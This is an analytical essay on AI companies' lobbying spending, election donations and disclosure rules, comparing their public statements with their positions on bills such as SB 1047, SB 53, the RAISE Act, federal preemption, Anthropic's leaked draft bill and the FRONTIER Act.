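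Anthropic's report is fairly detailed by industry standards. The act requires companies to list bill numbers "to the maximum extent practicable", but OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 named no bills. Its longest description was "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". Congress was debating whether to override state AI laws that quarter, but the report doesn't show whether OpenAI lobbied on the question.

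The act also does not require companies to report advertising that urges voters to call their representatives. In 1954 the Supreme Court upheld an older lobbying law by reading it to cover mainly direct contact with Congress. In 2007 senators voted 55 to 43 to drop a proposal to make paid campaigns of this kind reportable.

### What the companies spent

The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. A dash means the figure is in the public filings but not in the press counts used for the table.

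| | 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | First half of 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | — | — | — | 5.9 |
| Google | 13.10 | — | — | About 6.5 | — |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | — | — | About 5 | — |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | — | 1.25 | — | — |
| Anthropic | 3.13 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 3.53 | — |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 2.22 | — |
| Registration statements known to be under SEC review | | None announced | SpaceX; Anthropic from June 1; OpenAI from June 8 | | Anthropic, OpenAI |

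The 2025 figures for the four larger companies come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which took Meta's from Bloomberg. Those for Anthropic and OpenAI are sums of each company's quarterly reports, as listed by Legilist and Ithildin respectively. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, and those for the first half of that year come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays Financial Times reporting. Meta's third-quarter figure, the highest of any big technology company, comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

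POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' figures in the table add up to $4.4 million. The difference probably comes from outside lobbying firms, which file their own reports. Similarly, the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* put Anthropic's spending in the last quarter of 2025 at $1.1 million, while the company had reported $840,000. A company's own figure is supposed to include what it pays outside firms, so adding the firms' reports may count the same money twice.

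Companies can also choose how to calculate the lobbying spending they report. Anthropic used "Method A", which follows the lobbying act's definition of lobbying. Under "Method C", a company reports what tax law treats as lobbying, which includes some state lobbying and appeals to the public. Two companies that do the same work can therefore report different sums.

Even so, lobbying spending is clearly rising. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, though still far less than Meta. The AI developers also have far fewer lobbyists than the big technology companies. According to Fortune (2026), the six companies in the table employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, and 174 of them worked for Google's parent company or Meta.

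The figures provide little evidence that the companies lobbied more because they were about to list. Anthropic's lobbying spending rose most in the first quarter, from $840,000 to $1.56 million, before it sent anything to the SEC. Its fight with the Pentagon, which began in February, is a likelier cause. Lobbying kept rising while the SEC was reviewing the drafts, but it had also been rising for most of the previous two years.

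The timing of the reports matters more to investors. Anthropic published its prospectus and sold its shares in the fourth quarter, but its lobbying report for that quarter is not due until January 20, 2027. People who bought at the IPO price in November could not check what the company had lobbied on since the end of September.

### Money for elections

A company cannot legally give its own money to a candidate for Congress, but it can influence elections in three other ways, each with different disclosure rules.

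The company political action committee is the most transparent channel. It collects voluntary donations from employees and passes them to candidates in limited amounts. Anthropic set up its own, AnthroPAC, in April. Each employee can give it up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

Super PACs must name everyone who gives more than $200. They must also report large spending for or against a candidate within 48 hours, or within 24 hours in the last weeks before an election, which is much sooner than any lobbying report is due.

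501(c)(4) nonprofits, named after a section of the tax code, generally do not have to name their donors, provided that politics is not their main purpose. They must name donors who give specifically for election spending, but a donor can avoid this by giving for general purposes. When one of these nonprofits gives to a super PAC, the super PAC lists the nonprofit as the donor, and the public usually cannot see who funded the nonprofit.

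Three networks connected to AI companies used these routes in 2026. One of them, Leading the Future, is a super PAC that supports light regulation and a single set of national rules in place of state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker. Because this was Brockman's personal money, even a complete list of OpenAI's political spending would not include it.

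Leading the Future mostly advertises through other groups. In the second quarter it gave $10 million each to Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and American Mission, which works on Republican ones (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)). To find out who paid for a Think Big advertisement, a voter has to look up Think Big's donors and then Leading the Future's donors.

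Leading the Future's finances are also unclear. In April, the group announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). But in June, WYSU (2026) gave a total of just over $75 million, citing OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tallies federal filings. Pledges and money held by the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, may explain part of the gap. In October, The Intercept reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

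Public First Action, on the other side, is a nonprofit that wants stronger safeguards and is tied to three super PACs. Anthropic announced in February that it was giving the group $20 million (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026)), about ten times what the company reported for lobbying in the second quarter. The public knows about this gift because Anthropic chose to announce it. By contrast, Amodei's personal gift of $1 million appeared in a federal filing because it went to a super PAC (Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026)). The tracker found that Public First Action also received $30 million from donors it has not named, so the group discloses less about its donors than its opponent does, even though it campaigns for AI companies to be more open.

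Meta focused on the states. According to the tracker, it backed one committee for Texas races and another for Illinois races. The Illinois committee had spent $1.9 million. Two larger committees, with $45 million and $20 million, were inactive when the tracker was compiled.

### What the money bought

In the primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by the super PAC Leading the Future had won by the time CNBC counted, with one defeat and two results still to come. Public First Action had won 10 of its 11 races. These win rates can be misleading, because a super PAC can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed how well this works for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

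The AI networks directly opposed each other in only one big race, the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but this was a doubtful victory for Leading the Future because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

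AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, most of it before November. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly on safe seats. Among competitive races, it spent the most supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost. Stan put the spending on her at $4.8 million, while *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) put it at nearly $4.1 million.

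| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries | 25 of 28 candidates won, 1 lost, 2 pending | Won in 10 of 11 races |
| New York 12th district | Opposed Bores, who lost | Backed Bores, who lost |
| November wins | Mostly safe seats | Colorado 8th district, where it opposed the incumbent |
| November losses | South Carolina Senate; a North Carolina House candidate it had backed in the primary | An Alabama House candidate it had backed in the primary |

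White's figures cover only Congress, so they leave out Meta's spending on state candidates. Anyone who wants to trace that spending has to search state records.

Industry money went to both sides. By late June, groups favoring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the elections and their opponents $22 million, according to Fortune (2026), although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Leading the Future and Public First, which are on opposing sides, both helped Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida. Leading the Future had funded a PAC that supported him. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that Public First ran advertisements praising his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws. Leading the Future wants Congress to override those laws.

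Voters could learn most of this before they voted, but not what the donors expected in return or whether a lawmaker changed position to avoid becoming the next target. If fear of a super PAC is enough to sway a vote in Congress, the super PAC doesn't have to spend any money, so its influence won't appear in any filing.

### California, New York and Brussels

States have their own lobbying laws, which matter because states have passed most of the rules on frontier AI. Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). The legislature had passed the RAISE Act the month before, and the governor was still deciding whether to sign it.

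The European Union runs a joint Transparency Register for its Parliament, Council and Commission. It is weaker than American law in some ways, because organizations give their yearly costs only in broad bands and the main penalty for misleading entries is removal from the register. But an unregistered company cannot meet a commissioner, and the Commission publishes who met its commissioners and senior officials, when, and on what subject.

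| | US federal reports | California reports | EU register |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Every quarter | Every quarter | Every year |
| Spending | To the nearest $10,000 | Itemized payments | A broad band |
| Bills lobbied on | Yes, often vaguely | Yes | Main proposals |
| Position on each bill | No | No | No |
| Individual meetings | No | No | Yes, published by the officials |
| Campaigns aimed at the public | No, under Method A | Counted under other payments to influence policy | Counted in the yearly cost |

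A list of meetings like the EU's would fill the largest gap in the American reports. If US officials had to publish their meetings, readers could see that a company's chief executive met a senator the week before a vote, even if the executive spent less than 20 percent of his time on lobbying.

None of the three systems requires a company to state its position. Such a requirement would be practical, since Massachusetts and Colorado already make lobbyists state whether they support or oppose a bill. If the three systems did the same, anyone could compare Anthropic's or OpenAI's public statements with the positions it takes when lobbying.

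### What a stock market listing adds

Going public adds very little to what people can see of a company's lobbying, beyond the warnings about political risk in its filings. No SEC rule requires a listed company to publish figures on its political spending. It can face a fraud claim if it publishes false figures, but it can avoid that risk by publishing none. Some large listed companies disclose their spending voluntarily, often because shareholders have asked them to.

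In 2011 ten law professors petitioned the SEC to make listed companies disclose their political spending. They argued that shareholders cannot object to how their money is used if they do not know about it. The SEC received more than a million comments, most of them in favor. It put the idea on its list of planned rules, then took it off at the end of 2013, when it was behind on rules that Congress had ordered after the financial crisis. Business groups, led by the US Chamber of Commerce, had fought the petition, arguing that the sums were too small to matter to investors and that activists wanted the information to embarrass companies.

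Congress then imposed the ban, which it has attached to spending bills since 2015. It also covers gifts to nonprofits and dues paid to trade associations, the payments outsiders find hardest to trace. In 2021 the House passed a bill requiring disclosure by 215 votes to 214, but the Senate never voted on it. The DISCLOSE Act, a separate proposal to make politically active nonprofits name their large donors, has failed in the Senate several times since 2010.

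The results of lobbying can be worth far more than its cost. The argument that the sums are immaterial has some force, since Anthropic's $20 million gift equals less than three hours of its third-quarter revenue. But a law that let Anthropic's competitors train models without limits, or stopped Anthropic from using AI to build better AI, could change the company's value by hundreds of billions of dollars.

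### The case against fuller disclosure

The best argument against disclosure rules is that people who must reveal their political activity may be punished for it. In 1958 the Supreme Court barred Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organization whose members had faced violence and lost their jobs when their names became known. In 2021 the court relied on that case when it struck down a California rule that made charities give the state's attorney general the names of their major donors. Lobbying is also protected speech, and companies fear that having to state a position on every bill would discourage them from giving lawmakers frank advice.

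The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic may be a recent example, although the courts have disagreed about it. A smaller company that saw this might reasonably keep its opinions and donations to itself.

Keeping lobbying secret, however, gives a company little protection against government retaliation, because the officials who could retaliate are the ones it lobbied, and they already know its position. Secrecy instead hides that position from voters, investors and competitors. Anthropic had also stated its views on military use of AI openly, so a looser disclosure law would not have helped it.

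The reply is weaker for donations to nonprofits, because a senator may not know who paid for the advertisements against her and could punish the donor if she found out. Courts have exempted groups from disclosure when they can show a real danger of reprisals, as the Supreme Court did for the Socialist Workers Party in 1982. A company worth more than a trillion dollars would find that harder to show than a small party whose members had been harassed for years.

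The Supreme Court has generally been much more willing to uphold disclosure rules than limits on spending. In *Citizens United* (2010), which let companies spend without limit on elections, eight of the nine justices also upheld disclosure requirements. The majority reasoned that prompt disclosure would let shareholders check whether a company's political speech served its interest in making profits. In 2026, an Anthropic shareholder can find out within two days that a super PAC has bought an advertisement, but may never learn whether the company helped pay for it through a nonprofit.

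## Do AI companies lobby for the rules they say they want?

Lobbying reports leave out companies' positions, so most of what outsiders know about those positions comes from letters to lawmakers, freedom of information requests and leaks. This evidence probably overstates the gap between what companies say publicly and what they lobby for, because a memo that matches a company's public position is less likely to be leaked.

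The leading AI companies have all said they accept some regulation, and a few once asked for extensive regulation. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models, and Microsoft proposed a licensing system the same month. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in 2020 that AI was too important not to regulate. Meta has been the most skeptical, mainly because it feared strict rules would make it impossible to release models that anyone can download.

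### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In 2022, European lawmakers debated whether general-purpose models should count as high-risk regardless of how customers used them.

In June 2023 *TIME* published documents it had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3, its main model at the time, was not high-risk "by itself", although customers could put it to risky uses. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the main duties should fall on whoever used a model for something risky. When the documents came out, Altman was touring the world calling for AI regulation.

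The version of the act that the European Parliament approved that month gave general-purpose models separate, lighter duties instead of treating them as high-risk. OpenAI said it supported those duties. *TIME* judged the lobbying a success, but larger companies wanted the same change, so OpenAI's paper may have made little difference.

OpenAI's two positions conflict less than the headlines suggested, because Altman wanted oversight of very powerful future models, while the paper defended a much weaker model. The final act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and report serious incidents, which is fairly close to what Altman had requested. In July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a voluntary code for complying with these rules, and Meta refused. However, the public learned of OpenAI's requests nine months after it made them, and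 only because a journalist asked for the documents.

### California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan for any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut the model down. An early version would also have let the attorney general sue over poor precautions before any harm had happened.

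OpenAI opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter, arguing that Congress should handle such risks and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that the letter did not criticize a single provision. Google and Meta also opposed it.

Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if lawmakers changed it. In a letter quoted in a LessWrong forum discussion, *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, the company proposed "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". The state would punish companies that caused a catastrophe instead of telling them in advance how to prevent one. This is an odd position for a company that warns of irreversible disasters, since a fine could not undo them. Lawmakers made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, including dropping a planned regulatory agency. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's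 benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but Newsom vetoed it.

Amodei gave his own account in a reply to a critic on December 7, 2026. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) published it in Chinese translation. By his account, he concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and all of them detested it. He said he spent weeks drafting alternatives and trying to soften the industry's opposition, and that an investor threatened him for not opposing the bill outright. He also blamed safety advocates for pushing a bill so strong that it helped create a lasting coalition against regulation. Outsiders cannot check the private conversations, but Anthropic's 2024 letters fit his account.

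Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, California's 2025 law on published safety frameworks, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. The company said it preferred federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington acted. It had to change little to comply, because the bill would, as it wrote in the same post, "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed.

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. It asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government, and it welcomed the law after he signed it. A Meta spokesperson also called the law a positive step. Chamber of Progress, a trade group backed by Google, opposed the bill, which shows how a company can fund opposition without publicly opposing a bill itself. According to Amodei, Anthropic had drafted a stronger version that influenced the bill,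 but Wiener had to weaken it so that at least one other large developer would not oppose it.

New York's RAISE Act changed even more. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had taken no position but found some definitions too broad. He also warned that smaller companies could face huge fines for technical mistakes. Bores, who co-wrote the bill, answered that it covered only companies that spent very large sums on training. The AI Alliance, founded by Meta and IBM, called the bill unworkable.

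Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to replace most of it with text modeled on SB 53. The change removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fine to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. In both states, some companies that had resisted limits on what they could release accepted a law that mainly required them to publish documents.

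### Overriding state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Around the same time, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, said publicly that banning state rules would hold AI back. OpenAI and Google had already asked the White House in March for federal preemption, meaning a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject.

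CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that Amodei opposed the ban in a newspaper essay and proposed a national transparency standard. The news article *In 10 years, all bets are off* noted that such a standard could supersede state laws. He therefore opposed preemption without federal rules, but not all preemption. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws the administration opposed, but the effort stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

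The table sums up where the five companies stood. A dash means the company took no prominent public position.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sought lighter duties for its models, later signed the code | Signed the code | Wanted duties on users of models, later signed the code | Refused to sign the code | Wanted duties on users of models, later signed the code |
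| SB 1047 | Opposed | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed, by Amodei's account |
| SB 53 | Sought exemptions, then welcomed it | Endorsed | Backed a trade group that opposed it | Welcomed it after signing | — |
| RAISE Act | Welcomed the weaker version | Raised concerns, then welcomed the weaker version | — | Co-founded a group that opposed it | — |
| Preemption in 2025 | Asked for it | Opposed the ten-year ban | Asked for it | Reportedly lobbied for the ban | Reportedly lobbied for the ban |

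OpenAI and Microsoft changed their positions the most. Both proposed licenses in 2023, and in 2025 they sought, or reportedly sought, relief from state laws. Meta was the most consistent, because it generally said in public that it disliked such rules.

By 2026 the debate in Congress had moved to a trade in which companies would accept federal safety rules and states would lose some of their power to regulate. OpenAI proposed such a trade in early June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified preemption of state law "far more fully" than the methods for measuring risk, the danger thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Lawmakers would have to work out most of the safety rules themselves.

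The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. LawAI, a legal research institute, called it the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrowing its override of state laws and strengthening federal powers.

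### The bill Anthropic wrote

On June 10, Anthropic published its own plan, the Advanced AI Framework, which it summarized in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Under the plan, the government could block dangerous models and independent evaluators would review companies' tests. Anthropic also said Congress should override state law only with a federal law "at least as strong as" the framework. Amodei wrote in an accompanying essay that earlier, weaker measures had "felt like all that was possible". Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to protect its dominance.

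Four months later Anthropic faced the opposite accusation. On October 16, ten days before it made its prospectus public, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the state AI laws' threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The government could act before such harm occurred.

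Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its models. A company could pay its evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

The department could not then block the model on its own. It would have to ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to do so, and make its own detailed case. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public.

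### How it compares with the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced their revised draft as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They had narrowed the preemption clause after criticism (Whitford, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still wanted "critical changes" (ARI, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

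The table compares Anthropic's published framework, its leaked draft and the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft, October | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government may block a model | "Significant risk of catastrophic harm" | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 casualties | Same figures, also imminent |
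| Dangers covered | Biology, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Also chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and serious crimes by AI |
| Who decides | The government, with safeguards against misuse | A federal judge | The Commerce secretary, with court review later |
| Evaluators | Governments and industry set standards | Register, with no license or federal standards | Need a license and proof of independence for the main safety assessments |
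| State laws | Override them only with an equally strong federal law | Override those on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and stop states from suspending models | Override those on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting |

Suppose an evaluator finds that a released model can help amateurs make a deadly virus. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would learn of this within three days, prepare a case and try to persuade a judge. Under FRONTIER, the Commerce secretary could suspend the model immediately, without warning the company if the danger was too urgent to give notice. The company could ask the department for a hearing within 10 days, and the first order would last at most 45 days. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it. Until the final order was issued, a court could review the first order only on constitutional grounds. It could overturn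 a final order only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

Some of the criticism of Anthropic's draft also applies to FRONTIER. Both use the same casualty and damage figures, and both bar other federal officials from suspending a model because of an imminent catastrophe. FRONTIER also lets developers pay the auditors who check each year whether the developers follow their own safety frameworks. The most important differences are who can stop a model, who decides whether an evaluator is competent, and whether the rules can change. FRONTIER tells the department to review its minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year. Under Anthropic's draft, the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

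*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. By early December, Trahan had revised FRONTIER again. The new version still provides for independent evaluations and a power to block models, but it no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, although Trahan is still talking to him. Anthropic's draft therefore looks weaker on preemption than it did in October, when the main rival bill also overrode state laws.

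### Criticism and defense of the draft

Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators without licenses would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. A ban on payments tied to results would not remove this incentive, since a company could hire another evaluator next time.

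Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. Because the draft also stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risk, Calvin thought it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Hashim, editor of the news site Transformer, agreed and called the draft the work of a company protecting itself from a hostile government.

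Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the backlash put Anthropic "on the defensive". But after its dispute with the Pentagon, the company had good reason to fear that officials would abuse a power to block models. Earlier in 2026, the administration had also used export controls in a way that led Anthropic to take two models offline for everyone. FRONTIER would let the same government suspend a model for weeks with almost no involvement from a judge.

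Anthropic also put its ideas into legal language that others could criticize line by line, which makes the company easier to hold to account than one that publishes only principles. Hashim thought the draft was better than FRONTIER on companies' security, on models that escape containment and on the risks of automated AI research.

Amodei argued in December that a court's role might make regulation stricter. He wrote that an agency with unlimited power over releases can approve models carelessly, while one that must justify itself to a judge has to work rigorously. This is plausible, but he cited no evidence for it, and FRONTIER's officials would also have to give written reasons and face a court. His argument also does not address the objection about speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that the government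 must be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. An immediate order that a judge must fully review within days would address much of both Mowshowitz's concern and Anthropic's.

### Did the draft match the published framework?

An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill's general structure does match the framework. The framework also warned against "heavy-handed" government power, so its readers could have expected a role for the courts.

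The draft Anthropic offered lawmakers in October was weaker on other points. It did not have governments help set standards for evaluators or let regulation adapt as models improved, both of which Anthropic had wanted in June. It also included preemption, which Anthropic had said was acceptable only in a law as strong as the framework.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, responded within days. He said a few congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything the company hoped to see in law. He conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*) and promised to rewrite it so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the casualty threshold.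 He promised only more discussion of the high burden of proof for blocking a model.

Amodei went further in his December post, taking responsibility for the mistakes and admitting that he had never read the draft, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) also reported. He described it as one small part of a longer process and not even a first draft of a full law. That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". His failure to read the bill is also striking, since his staff were showing it to Congress and his company considers AI policy vital.

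Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. This is a clear change from the October draft and somewhat stricter than the June framework, which accepted preemption of state laws if the federal law was strong enough. He nevertheless maintained that Anthropic had always lobbied for what it published.

### What researchers have found about industry influence

Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of regulatory capture, which happens when regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. The experts worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The study describes how experts selected by the researchers think influence works, but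 it doesn't measure how often companies succeed.

Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith compared positions more systematically by analyzing public responses to the European Commission's consultations on AI regulation. Every type of organization, including business, expressed concerns about AI and supported some regulation. But businesses worried less about AI's harms and preferred laxer rules than other groups did, especially in countries with strong AI industries. A company's stated support for regulation is therefore almost useless as a description of its position, since nearly every respondent expressed it. The study covers only public responses, so it would miss anything organizations said only in meetings.

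Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, 84 of them with companies or trade associations. This gave companies far more chances than anyone else to raise objections. The count doesn't show how much influence they had, and officials may need technical information that only companies have.

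This research suggests that agenda-setting deserves more attention than votes on a finished bill. Anthropic's draft could have shaped a law even if no member of Congress had introduced it, because lawmakers with small staffs often start from text someone else wrote.

### How to tell an honest objection from a stalling tactic

A company can support a goal and oppose a particular bill without being dishonest. SB 1047 and SB 53 both dealt with catastrophic risk, but SB 1047 would have made companies take precautions, while SB 53 mostly made them describe the precautions they chose. A company could sincerely want outside testing of AI models and still think a bill gives that job to the wrong agency. Companies also know things about training models that lawmakers don't, and some of their objections are correct.

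Four questions help to separate an honest objection from an attempt to avoid regulation:

1. Did the company name the provisions it disliked and suggest wording that would still achieve the goal?
2. Did it support the bill after lawmakers made those changes?
3. Did it tell the public what it told lawmakers?
4. Has it ever asked for a change that would make the rules stricter for itself?

The second question is the most useful, because a company that is stalling will find a new objection once lawmakers have dealt with the old one. But it can miss a company that honestly supports a bill because its own amendments have made the bill harmless. The fourth question helps to identify those cases.

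| | Named a workable change? | Supported the result? | Same message in public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on the EU AI Act | Yes | Largely, since it signed the code | Not at the time |
| OpenAI on SB 1047 | No, it wanted a federal law instead | Not tested | Yes |
| Anthropic on SB 1047 | Yes | Yes, cautiously | Yes |
| Microsoft on the ten-year ban | None reported | Not tested | No, if the press reports are right |
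| Anthropic's leaked draft | It wrote its own text | Not tested yet | Only in part |

OpenAI's conduct on California's SB 1047 looks worse than its conduct in Europe, though the European episode caused a bigger scandal. It made a specific argument in Europe and later accepted rules for powerful models. In California, it said Congress should act, but in 2025 it asked the White House to override state laws while keeping federal cooperation voluntary.

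Anthropic does best on the fourth question. In its June framework, it asked for a power to block models that neither California nor New York had enacted. Amodei said the company had promoted bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and had played a key part in passing the Illinois law. Outsiders can check at least the Massachusetts claim, because lobbyists there must disclose their positions. But the most important changes Anthropic requested to SB 1047 weakened the state's power to act before a disaster.

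The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, may soon provide a better test. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let a federal agency limit how fast models' capabilities grow. Amodei has said Anthropic will support mandatory audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and waiting periods to slow down AI that builds better AI. OpenAI has called for limits on superintelligence. Both companies may have fair objections to the draft, which would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models. If they oppose it, the changes they propose will show whether they object to the liability clause or to the limits they asked for.

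## Have AI companies kept their earlier safety commitments?

It will take months to learn whether Anthropic and OpenAI support the limits they have asked for, but their promises from 2023 and 2024 are old enough to check now. The first large set dates from July 2023, when seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, including to test models for dangers, protect them from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. Nine more companies signed over the following year.

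### Three attempts to keep score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. The researchers searched what the 16 companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two of them scored every answer separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.

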